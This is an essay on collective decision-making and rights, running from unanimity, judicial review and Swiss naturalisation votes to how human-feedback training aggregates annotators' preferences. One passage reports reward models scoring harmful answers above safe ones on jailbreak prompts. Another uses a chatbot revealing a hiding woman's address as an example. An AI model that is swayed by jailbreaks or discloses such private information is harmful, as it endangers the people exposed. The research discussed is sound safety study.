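Unanimity is the benchmark because only it eliminates external costs, the losses a decision imposes on people who have not agreed to it. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if reaching a decision took no time or effort, a rational person would always support requiring everyone's consent. Anyone who stood to lose from a measure could hold out for compensation, so whatever passed would leave nobody worse off by her own judgment. Each resident who voted for a measure would also waive any right of hers that it would otherwise violate, so the decision would override no one's rights. Requiring fewer votes saves time but sometimes imposes such losses.

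Buchanan and Tullock can still defend majority rule as something people would accept in advance. A resident who expects hundreds of small decisions about lamps and benches may prefer losing some of them to bargaining over every one. If she actually agreed to such a rule, her agreement would explain why she has a duty to accept a result she dislikes. But most people have never agreed to their constitution, as Huemer insists. Treating them as if they had, because agreeing would have been rational, repeats the mistake in Gibbard's rule, under which Prude's right counted as waived merely because he had a reason to waive it.

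The benchmark also favours whatever arrangement already exists. A unanimity rule lets the owner of a factory that already emits smoke veto clean air, and it lets any slaveholder block abolition where slavery is legal. In Rae's model, a rejected improvement is as much a loss as an unwanted measure, so the model does not support unanimity.

Requiring more votes does not protect every minority. On a council with two groups of three members and one group of two, a proposal that needs five of the eight votes can pass with the support of any two groups. If it needs six, the only two groups that can pass it together are the larger ones, so the smallest group can no longer help either of them win. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt distinguish the American Bill of Rights, which protects individuals, from supermajority rules such as the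 Senate filibuster, which protect the interests, though arguably not the rights, of a minority of legislators.

If the street required unanimity for any change of colour, the owner could keep her walls pink if they already were. But if they were white when she moved in, a single neighbour could stop her from ever painting them pink. A right to choose the colour would protect her in both cases, without a vote.

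## Who should decide which rights a vote cannot touch?

To protect the owner of the pink walls, a town can give every householder a right to choose her own wall colour that no vote can override. But someone has to decide whether wall colour belongs on the list of protected rights. If the residents decide by majority, the neighbours who want white walls can vote to leave it off. If a judge decides, the neighbours can ask who gave her the authority, and then who gave it to the people who appointed her.

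This regress matters mainly because people disagree about rights, even when they care about them. Two people devoted to free speech can disagree about whether it covers racist abuse. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) considers the suggestion that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights. He points out that this is no use to people who disagree about whether a decision violates them. They need a procedure for settling that question.

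People who disagree about rights will also disagree about which procedure should settle their disputes. Christiano objected to Waldron that if every dispute needs a higher procedure to resolve it, the search for procedures never ends. Waldron answers that people have to choose some procedure anyway, and that they can't avoid asking which one is fair just because they disagree about it. He is right, but no procedure can get all its authority from an earlier one, so at some point people must accept a procedure on its merits, perhaps because it treats them as equals. Someone who accepts equal votes on those terms has no general reason to complain when others accept freedom of worship in the same way.

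### Choosing the rules before playing

Defenders of game forms face the same question, because someone has to list the actions open to each person. Sen made this point in 1992, writing that we "must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'" (quoted in Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008, *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*). He thought we should look instead at how a society decides which actions are open to whom.

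The economist Michael Farrell suggested in 1976 that purely private matters should stay off the public agenda. Two outcomes that differ only in the colour of someone's bedroom would count as one outcome for society, and that person would choose between them. But in a passage that Gotoh and colleagues quote, he admitted that people would have to settle what counts as private through value judgements and political dispute. Few people would claim a say in how someone else sleeps, but it is harder to decide whether smoking in a shared space, as in Peleg's office example, is a private matter.

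Suzumura and Yoshihara use the example of a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The smoker would most like to smoke alone there, but would rather smoke beside the non-smoker than not smoke. The non-smoker would most like to stay in clean air, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. The train company can choose between two rules.

| Rule | What the smoker can make sure of | What the non-smoker can make sure of | Result |
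|---|---|---|---|
| He may smoke freely | smoke, or no smoke | not having to sit in smoke | he smokes and she leaves |
| He may smoke only if she permits it | no smoke | no smoke | nobody smokes and both stay |

Choosing a rule therefore means assigning rights. Pattanaik and Suzumura proposed in the 1990s that people could choose the rule collectively and then act as they please within it. To choose the rule, people would rank combinations of a rule and the outcome it would lead to, and society would use these rankings to select one. The rankings can reflect more than the outcome, because people may care how it comes about. Arrow had already noticed that someone might prefer a given distribution of goods if it came from a free market rather than government rationing.

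Suzumura and Yoshihara asked whether a procedure for the first stage could satisfy Arrow's conditions of unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship and still select a good rule. That rule must meet three requirements:

- It must give everyone the power to exclude at least one outcome.
- Whatever people's preferences turn out to be, it must allow an outcome that nobody could improve for herself by changing only her own action.
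- When such stable outcomes exist, at least one must be efficient.

Self-interest alone does not produce such a procedure. Suppose people rank outcomes under the same rule by their own tastes and, when two rules lead to the same outcome, prefer the rule that gives them more power. Arrow's problem then applies to choosing rules as well, because any procedure that respects unanimity and independence must follow one person's ranking of the rules. If the chosen rule must also remain the best choice however tastes change later, the procedure selects rules that make that person a dictator over outcomes.

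Suzumura and Yoshihara's solution demands a lot of the other people. Each of them must reject any rule that leaves her powerless, whatever she would gain from it. In the train, the non-smoker would have to reject a rule that gave the smoker complete control, even if she knew he would use it to keep the air clean. If the rule must also suit every future set of tastes, everyone has to compare the remaining rules without considering their results at all, and it is hard to imagine anyone judging a smoking rule that way.

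Their proof is also less democratic than it sounds. The procedure they construct puts rules that leave any of the others powerless at the bottom. It ranks the remaining rules as the potential dictator does, and consults other people only to break his ties. He isn't formally a dictator, since he cannot choose a rule that strips any of the others of all power, but few people would call this a fair way to write a constitution. (The proof shows only that at least one suitable procedure exists, so there may be fairer ones.)

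The condition that everyone must have some power is also weak. Both rules for the train satisfy it, although the smoker's only power under the second is to make sure he doesn't smoke. Suzumura and Yoshihara accept that the choice between such rules depends on how people rank them, which the design of the procedure cannot settle. Their answer to Sen is therefore that people can confer rights on one another by a collective decision, provided they already value having rights. The theorem does not determine which rights those should be.

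### The case against leaving it to judges

Many countries let courts decide. Under what Waldron calls strong judicial review, judges can refuse to apply an elected legislature's law if they think it violates someone's rights. Under weak review, as in Britain, they can declare that a law raises a serious question of rights, but the law remains in force unless Parliament changes it. Waldron opposes only strong review of legislation, and he accepts that courts should check what officials do.

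His argument applies to a society that meets four conditions:

- Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, with a legislature that all adults help to elect.
- Its courts are independent and also work reasonably well.
- Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- They nevertheless disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights are.

Waldron argues partly from results. He sees no good reason to think judges identify rights more accurately than legislators do. Legislators can debate a moral question directly, while judges spend much of their time on precedents and the wording of old texts. He cites the British Parliament of the 1960s, which liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished capital punishment for murder without a court forcing it to. American judges of the late nineteenth and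 early twentieth centuries, by contrast, struck down about 170 laws on labour relations and working conditions. A defender of courts can reply with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racially segregated schools, and Waldron doesn't deny its value. He concludes only that the record does not clearly favour judges.

The rest of Waldron's argument is about fairness. A citizen who thinks a new law violates her rights might ask why these few hundred legislators should decide, and why the votes of those who agreed with her did not count for more. Waldron thinks a democracy has decent answers. The citizen had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and majority rule among them roughly extends that equality to the final decision.

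If nine judges reject her view of her rights, she can ask the same two questions, but the answers are much worse. Elected politicians appointed the judges, but voters can't remove them. The judges also decide by majority vote, sometimes by five to four. Majority rule is fair among people who are entitled to an equal say, but judges represent nobody and have no such entitlement, so their voting is at best a convenient way to reach a result.

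Defenders of courts often reply that judges only enforce promises that the people made to themselves in a bill of rights, as Ulysses's sailors kept him tied to the mast on his own orders. Waldron answers that these promises are too general to decide specific cases. A citizen who voted for "freedom of religion" was not voting on whether a religious employer may ignore a particular labour law. Judges who settle a dispute about what the promise meant are therefore giving their own answer.

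This argument is powerful as long as its conditions hold, but whether they hold is often part of the dispute. A minority will say that the majority is not seriously committed to its rights, and the majority will usually deny it. If the legislature decides whether Waldron's third condition is satisfied, it judges its own case. Waldron allows that judicial review may be necessary where prejudice has corrupted a legislature, so someone outside the legislature may have to decide when that has happened.

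He also limits the argument in a footnote. Dworkin persuaded him that the passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them goes overboard, though they may vote between general rules, such as drawing straws or choosing the oldest. By this standard, neighbours should not vote on one owner's walls, but a town could vote on a rule about every house. The distinction is useful but easy to evade. If everyone in the boat knows who is oldest, a vote for that rule is a vote against him, just as a vote to ban pink paint in a town with one pink house is a vote against its owner.

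### Rights that democracy depends on

In *Freedom's Law* (1996), Dworkin argued that a court can overrule a majority without taking anything from democracy. On his view, a majority has authority over a person only if the community treats her as a full member. She must have a vote and freedom of speech, and others must give her interests equal concern. Suppose a town bars tenants from voting and then decides by a large majority to put a special tax on them. Dworkin would not count this as a democratic decision, because the tenants had no vote, so judges who strike down the tax take nothing from democracy.

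Before people can vote on anything, including who may vote, someone must already have decided who the voters are. Citizens who want to decide everything by majority therefore rely on at least one decision that no majority of theirs made.

But people also disagree about what full membership requires, including whether it forbids limits on campaign spending or demands them. Waldron objects that if judges settle that dispute, other citizens lose their say over it, which is a loss even when the judges are right. Similarly, a general who seizes power and gives women the vote has improved a country's democracy by undemocratic means. Dworkin accepted that his account of democracy does not determine which institution should interpret it, and thought a society should choose whichever one is likely to give the best answers. The choice then depends on results, where Waldron thinks neither side has a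 clear advantage.

### Two vetoes instead of one

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, grants for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights, but argues that a society could still have good reason to use both. In an American federal criminal trial, any one of the twelve jurors can block a conviction. A majority vote would produce fewer mistakes overall, but people accept more mistaken acquittals so that fewer innocent defendants are convicted. Fallon thinks the same reasoning can apply to rights if wrongly denying a right is worse than wrongly granting one.

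Suppose a legislature considers 1,000 bills, of which 200 would violate someone's rights and 800 are harmless. The legislature misjudges one bill in ten of each kind. A court then reviews the bills that pass and makes mistakes at the same rate, independently of the legislature.

| | Violating bills that become law | Harmless bills blocked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature alone | 20 | 80 | 100 |
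| Legislature and court | 2 | 152 | 154 |

Adding the court prevents 18 violations but blocks another 72 harmless laws. Total mistakes rise by more than half, but adding the court is still worthwhile if a violation is more than four times as bad as the loss of a harmless law. Replacing the legislature with the court would not help, because the court alone would make the same 100 mistakes. So even if judges have no special insight, as Waldron argues, he could be wrong to conclude that their veto does no good.

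Like Condorcet's argument for majorities, this argument depends on mistakes being independent. If judges share the legislators' prejudices, they will approve the same 20 bad laws, and the second veto will only add delay. Fallon therefore assumes that judges are better placed than legislators to notice certain serious threats to rights. He also assumes that some rights deserve more protection than others, that passing laws is more likely to violate fundamental rights than failing to pass them, and that protecting rights too much will do less moral harm than protecting them too little. He guesses that these assumptions hold in most Western democracies, but doesn't try to prove it.

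The assumption about passing laws is the most doubtful. A child whose town has no school suffers because nobody has legislated. Waldron observes that a court can also violate rights by striking down a law meant to protect them. If judges throw out a limit on working hours because it interferes with freedom of contract, an exhausted worker may well think the judges have violated his rights to protect his employer's. Fallon agrees that courts should play a smaller part when giving one right more protection means giving another less.

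His argument is therefore strongest where only one side has a right at stake. If a court wrongly lets the owner keep her pink walls, it disappoints some neighbours, but if it wrongly upholds an order to repaint them, it takes away a decision that was hers to make. His argument is much weaker when a landlord's freedom of religion conflicts with a tenant's right not to suffer discrimination.

Fallon also rejects Waldron's view of legitimacy as too narrow. He argues that people have reason to respect a decision they dislike not only because they had an equal say in it, but also because the institutions behind it are good at protecting rights. If a second veto, held by judges, makes violations rarer, it can make the system more legitimate even though judges have few democratic credentials.

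The legal scholar Allan Hutchinson (2009) thinks both Waldron and Fallon concede too much. He doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for saying which decisions about rights are correct, and argues that without them, every argument from results depends on an argument about procedure. This would undermine Fallon's comparison, since nobody could tell which way a court had erred. His view has a serious drawback, though. When a majority closes a minority's temple, someone who accepts the view can ask whether the procedure was fair, but if it was, they can't say with any confidence that the worshippers were wronged.

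### Minority rights on the American ballot

Some arguments about who should decide depend on results, and much of the evidence comes from American states and towns where citizens vote directly on laws. In a 1997 article, the political scientist Barbara Gamble examined three decades of votes on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, official-English laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved more than three-quarters of the measures that restricted civil rights, compared with only about a third of initiatives and popular referendums in general.

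Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied in 1998 that the size of the electorate matters. In votes on gay rights, small communities produced restrictive results more often than large ones did. James Madison had predicted in the 1780s that an oppressive majority would be harder to form in a large republic because it contains so many groups. A high rate of losses in small towns may therefore be a poor guide to statewide votes.

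Gamble's figures also cannot show how minorities would have fared without direct votes. Legislators might have passed some of the same restrictions. Campaigners choose which measures to put on the ballot and where, and they have good reason to choose places where they expect to win.

In 2002, Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch used surveys of Californian voters to see how often members of each racial or ethnic group ended up on the winning side of ballot propositions. Black, Latino and Asian American voters did so nearly as often as white voters. But on a small set of propositions aimed at minorities, Latino voters in particular lost much more often.

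That exception is what matters for rights. In 1994, Californians passed Proposition 187, which would have shut unauthorised immigrants out of public schools and most public health care. Most Latino voters opposed it, and a federal court blocked most of it from taking effect. A Latino citizen may have won a dozen other votes about bonds and insurance, but those wins would not have let an excluded child back into school. A group's average success across all subjects can show that it has influence, but not that its rights are safe, because a right protects its holder on the particular occasion when others want to take something from her.

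Later work on gay rights is closer to Gamble's conclusion. Donald Haider-Markel, Alana Querze and Kara Lindaman reported in 2007 that opponents of gay rights did better in direct votes than in legislatures, and Daniel Lewis found in 2011 that states with direct democracy were more likely to ban same-sex marriage. These comparisons are more relevant than a count of ballot results, but states with and without ballot initiatives differ in many other ways, and opinion on gay rights has changed a great deal since then.

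Legislatures also have poor records on minority rights. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does direct democracy hurt immigrant minorities?*, quote a 2005 review by the economist John Matsusaka, who pointed out that legislatures passed almost all the racial segregation laws of the American South. Elected representatives also interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Matsusaka found no convincing evidence that direct democracy undermines minority rights more regularly than legislatures do. Such evidence would require cases in which the same kind of decision passed from voters to representatives for reasons unrelated to local opinion.

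### When Swiss voters lost the decision

An immigrant who wants Swiss citizenship applies to the municipality where she lives. In some municipalities an elected council decided on applications, while in others the citizens voted on each applicant. Before some of these votes, the citizens received official leaflets describing the applicants.

*Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) used these leaflets to compare applicants on much the same information that voters had. It found that country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic, including language skills, economic position and how well the applicant had integrated. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received an average share of "no" votes about 40 per cent higher than that of otherwise similar applicants from richer countries in northern and western Europe. They were also more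 than ten times as likely to be rejected as applicants from countries such as Italy.

The two figures are consistent because an applicant needed only a majority. If 36 voters in 100 would reject a typical Italian applicant, she passes comfortably. If the share of "no" votes is 40 per cent higher for a similar Turkish applicant, about 50 in 100 reject him, and a handful of votes decide whether he becomes a citizen. Moderate prejudice among voters can therefore produce a very large difference in results.

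In March 2000, voters in Emmen, a town near Lucerne, accepted Italian applicants for citizenship and turned down those from the former Yugoslavia. Some of the rejected applicants went to court, and in July 2003 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the rejections were discriminatory. On the same day, in a case about a proposal to introduce such votes in the city of Zurich, the court held that applicants are entitled to reasons for a refusal and that a secret ballot cannot provide them. Municipalities that had used ballots then had to find another procedure, and many gave the decision to their elected councils.

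Hainmueller and Hangartner used this change to compare the two methods in about 1,400 municipalities between 1991 and 2009. To allow for national trends, they compared changes in naturalisation rates in places that had to switch with those in places that kept the same procedure. Because the judges forced the switch, it did not simply reflect growing sympathy for immigrants in the towns that made it. Naturalisation rates rose by about 60 per cent once politicians decided instead of voters. For example, a rate of two in every hundred eligible immigrants a year would have risen to about three.

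Hainmueller and Hangartner suggest that naturalisation increased because councillors have to give reasons. The change in who decides does not by itself explain the increase, since the same voters elect the councillors. But a councillor has to justify a refusal formally and knows that a court may examine it, whereas a voter can reject a qualified applicant because of her surname and never explain himself. Hainmueller and Hangartner found that naturalisation increased most among more marginalised groups, in places with more hostile voters, and where the possibility of going to court was more prominent, which supports this explanation.

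Those details make the study awkward for both sides of the argument about courts. Waldron could cite it as evidence that elected representatives can protect an unpopular minority from prejudice. But judges could review the councillors' decisions, so the study does not show how councillors would have behaved without that oversight. It fits Fallon's proposal better, since two bodies could protect an applicant instead of one. It does not test either man's main argument, which concerns general laws, because the Swiss voters were judging one person at a time, like the passengers in Waldron's lifeboat.

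A higher approval rate also does not show that a council respects rights better, since a council that approved everyone would have an even higher rate, and many Swiss citizens would deny that any foreigner has a right to join them. The discrimination findings are stronger evidence about rights because they do not depend on a right to citizenship. Even if a town may refuse people for many reasons, an applicant can have a claim not to be refused because of where she was born, and the voters plainly infringed that claim more often than chance or poor language skills could explain.

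These figures don't show who has the standing to decide. A foreign governor might have treated applicants more fairly than either the voters or the councillors did, but hardly anyone in Switzerland would have thought this entitled him to decide who became a citizen. Waldron does accept that if one institution were clearly better at determining people's rights, this would count very heavily in its favour. Fallon considers a good record itself one source of legitimacy. The Swiss results therefore give both of them a reason to take citizenship decisions away from voters, but a further argument about equality is needed to show that the council, rather than some other fair-minded body, should make those decisions.

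In June 2008, nearly 64 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional initiative that would have let municipalities restore popular votes on citizenship and made the results final. Judges had imposed the limit on such votes, but a majority chose to keep it, so its opponents can no longer object that nobody asked the citizens. If the initiative had passed, an applicant whom a town refused because she was born in Turkey would have had the same complaint as before.

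## How does training on human feedback combine people's judgments, and whom does it overrule?

Developers of AI chatbots ask people to compare a chatbot's answers, and these comparisons shape how it answers everyone else. Unlike the voters of Emmen, who knew they were deciding who could become a citizen, these people may not think of themselves as voting. But training still combines their judgments into one result, so it needs some way to resolve their disagreements.

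### From comparisons to behaviour

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. That alone doesn't teach it which answers people want. Nobody can write down complete rules for a good answer, but most people can recognise one when they see it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on that ability and has three steps:

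1. People called annotators read a question with two possible answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a numerical score.
3. Developers train the language model further, so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. A penalty limits how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores *d* points more than its rival has a 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) chance of being chosen. That chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 88 per cent when the lead is 2 points.

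Giving each answer a single score makes sense if all annotators are judging the same quality and sometimes make mistakes. But people also disagree because they value different things. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that in that case fitting a reward model means combining preferences, which makes it a subject for social choice theory.

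### Why the reward model follows the Borda rule

Their survey presents a theorem that identifies the rule. In an idealised setting, the reward model ranks answers to a question exactly as the Borda rule does. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. The proof has three steps:

1. Raising an answer's score raises the share of comparisons that the model predicts it will win. At the best fit, no small change to the score improves the predictions, so the predicted share must equal the actual share, which is the answer's Borda score.
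2. Against the same set of rivals, an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted share.
3. One answer therefore scores higher than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so that the developers know what share of people prefers one answer to the other in every pair. It also assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently, and that some finite set of scores fits best. Real reward models meet the first two conditions only approximately, because they learn from a small sample of comparisons and must use the same internal settings to score every answer.

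Suppose a user asks where a named private person lives. One answer gives her address and the other withholds it, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer the first. The scores fit best when they predict that 60 per cent share, which requires the first answer to score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the second.

The third step of training can enlarge this majority. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(*β* × score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Here *β* is the training strength, and a larger *β* means a weaker penalty for changing the model. When *β* is 5, the odds of giving the address rise by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6. If both answers were equally likely at first, the chatbot ends up giving the address about 88 per cent of the time.

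| Training strength | Chance of giving the address if it was 50% before | Chance if it was 1% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 37% |

At a strength of 1 and even starting odds, the chatbot's answers split in the same proportions as the annotators. As the strength increases, the chatbot gives the minority's preferred answer less often. The last column shows that the outcome also depends on how the language model answered before any annotator judged it.

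Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems discard minority votes before this stage, treating them as noise and relabelling each comparison with the majority's choice. A 60 per cent majority then counts the same as a unanimous one, and the reward model ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes, a method called the Copeland rule.

### Adding a third answer

The Borda rule can also protect a minority by favouring a compromise. Suppose the chatbot could instead suggest writing to the woman at work, or could refuse without explanation.

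| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | give the address | suggest writing to her at work | refuse |
| 40% | suggest writing to her at work | refuse | give the address |

The address wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. The suggestion wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the address and all of its comparisons with the refusal, for an average of 70 per cent. The suggestion therefore has the highest score, although a majority prefers the address. With equal starting chances and a training strength of 5, the chatbot makes the suggestion about 82 per cent of the time.

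This protection is easily lost. If annotators never see the refusal, only two answers remain and the address wins again, even though nobody ranked the refusal first. If the comparisons include four wordings of the address answer, and annotators have no preference among them, each wording also beats the suggestion by a small margin. Such near-copies are common because a language model often words the same answer in several ways. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but developers then have to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

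Annotators can also gain by lying. In this example, members of the majority could claim to prefer the refusal to the suggestion. If slightly more than a third of them did so, the suggestion's average would fall below 60 per cent and the address would win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Borda rule is well known for creating this incentive.

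### The person whose address it is

The woman who lives at the address has more at stake than any of the annotators. If she is one of a thousand annotators, she has one vote in a thousand. Usually she has no vote and doesn't know that anyone is comparing answers about her. A reward model also scores answers that nobody has compared, so it can affect her even if no annotator has seen her name. If annotators preferred answers that gave other people's addresses, the model could extend that preference to hers.

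Majority rule gives such a result no authority over her. Christiano's defence of majority rule depends on everyone affected having an equal say, and she had no say. The annotators also cannot waive her right for her, just as four neighbours cannot waive the owner's right over her own walls.

A welfare sum doesn't justify the result any better. Suppose 600 annotators each gain 1 unit from an answer that gives the woman's address, and 400 each gain 1 unit from an answer that withholds it. She is hiding from a violent former husband and loses 10,000 units if the chatbot reveals where she lives. A sum that includes her loss favours withholding the address. But a comparison records only which answer an annotator chose, so the data would look the same if disclosure merely brought her unwanted post.

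Most annotators might well prefer answers that protect a stranger's privacy, and the chatbot would then learn to protect it. But unless developers add a separate limit, the stranger is protected only as long as enough annotators favor it.

### When a minority cares much more

Annotators who do take part can face a similar problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made each comparison. They imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms those who need the grant to afford college.

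Suppose 80 customers each lose 1 unit from reading about the grant and 20 each gain 50. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 920 units but loses the comparison by 80 to 20. Majority rule would lead to the same mistake. The low-income students have votes, unlike the woman whose address is at issue, but there are too few of them to win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when context is hidden, no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that developers should always follow the strongest feelings.

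Their experiment used a public set of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 per cent of these prompts, compared with 52.4 per cent for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1 per cent for a standard model trained on both.

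They also trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. When they compared answers by the low end of that range, the harmful answer scored higher for only 13.4 per cent of the prompts. The model's accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66.2 per cent, slightly below the standard model's 68.2. These results are encouraging evidence that disagreement contains useful information. But the method can detect a danger only if some annotators' choices reflect it, so it would miss the risk to the woman if no annotator had considered that risk.

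### How much welfare comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

In their model, the more an annotator prefers one answer to another, the more reliably they choose it. Suppose annotators pick the answer they prefer 99.3 per cent of the time when they gain 1 unit more from it, and 62 per cent of the time when they gain 0.1 units more. Suppose also that about 20 per cent of annotators get 1 unit from one of the many possible answers and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from that answer and 0.1 units from each of the others.

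The special answer then wins half its comparisons with each of the others, because a small group reliably supports it and a large group opposes it only slightly more often than not. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, because nobody has a preference between them. If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can identify the special answer. It gives people 0.20 units of welfare on average, and every other answer gives them only 0.08, so choosing wrongly loses about 60 per cent of the achievable welfare.

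Gölz and colleagues proved that at this level of reliability, no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. This limit rises as annotators become more reliable, because someone who always picks the answer she prefers reveals nothing about how much she prefers it.

For very reliable annotators, the distortion of standard feedback training is at least about twice this limit. It can be far larger when a penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average when the two are compared, without giving each answer a single score. If majority preferences form a cycle, as in the stairwell example, it can divide the chatbot's answers among the options in the cycle.

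A distortion of 1, the best possible, would still not protect the woman, because the average counts only the welfare of people who receive the answers. A chatbot could maximize that average by telling them where she lives.

### Overruling everyone at once

The idealised reward model always respects a unanimous preference, because the Borda rule does. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed that this can fail for reward models that cannot score each answer independently. They studied linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. For a broad class of fitting methods, including the standard one, they constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one answer but the model scores another higher.

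Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with a simpler case that needs only one annotator. Suppose the model represents answers by how detailed and how discreet they are. The annotator cares mostly about discretion, so her own weights are 0.1 for detail and 1 for discretion.

| Answer | Detail | Discretion | Value to the annotator |
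|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Discreet | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She prefers the discreet answer to the plain one. Suppose the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1, so that more weight on one feature leaves less for the other. The full answer wins two of the three comparisons, and in both it has far more detail than its rival. The model therefore fits best with nearly all its weight on detail, so it ranks the plain answer above the discreet one, contrary to the preference of the only person it learned from.

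When annotators disagree, their disagreement can limit the weights even without a rule limiting them, because a large gap in scores that fits one person's choices fits the opposite choices badly. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with more complex reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width.

These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often deployed chatbots fail this way. Halpern and colleagues also concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. The results still matter for rights because even if every annotator were persuaded to protect private addresses, the reward model could still rank the answers incorrectly.

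### Remedies proposed in 2026

One possible repair is to choose the comparisons more carefully. Hollender and Kraiczy proved, under suitable assumptions, that linear models respect unanimity if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Developers could select or reweight their data to come closer to meeting these conditions. Even then, the model may contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a new algorithm for fitting linear models. On both artificial and real data, the algorithm violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard method.

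Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model given few features of each answer treats different answers as the same. Adding features lets the model tell them apart, but may also expose majority cycles that no single set of scores can fit. In their experiments, an intermediate level of detail often worked best.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, drop the assumption that everyone should get the same answers. Many chatbots have information about their users, such as settings and saved instructions. The paper's method uses this information to serve overlapping groups differently, and guarantees each group a share of the welfare that the best fixed mixture of answers would give it. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group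 had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

This is an improvement when the users are the only people affected, as with coffee. If the chatbot could identify the low-income students, it could also help them by telling them about the grant without bothering anyone else. But it could make things worse for the woman. The 60 per cent who want her address could receive it nearly every time, and a man looking for her would probably be among them. The other 40 per cent would never see it, so both groups would be satisfied.

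### Does Sen's theorem make universal alignment impossible?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) argues that no improvement in method can make an AI system act in accordance with everyone's intentions and values. Mishra treats annotators as voters and applies Sen's theorem that minimal liberty conflicts with the Pareto principle. He concludes that democratic training on human feedback cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator.

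In Mishra's example, two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that its agenda is complicated. Annotator A ranks them, from best to worst, "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". Annotator B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist", and that this leads to an inconsistency.

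This case involves no inconsistency, because the only preference the two annotators share is for "complicated" over "fascist", and the ranking respects it. To reproduce Sen's circle, B would have to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last, which would be strange for someone who wants to defend the party.

A faulty example doesn't refute the theorem, but the theorem also requires that each person have a protected choice. Mishra defines this as a choice between options that differ only in features private to that person. What a chatbot tells millions of users about a political party is not private to either annotator. B may have a right to say that the party isn't fascist, but a chatbot that says otherwise doesn't stop him. Without protected choices, A and B simply disagree about a shared answer, as residents might disagree about a street lamp.

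Mishra's other example, a student who prefers not to see language she considers racist, is closer to a private matter because it concerns what appears on her own screen. But if the chatbot can answer each student separately, it can follow each one's wishes about her own screen. Sen's conflict returns only if students also have preferences about what others read and the system must follow any preference they all share.

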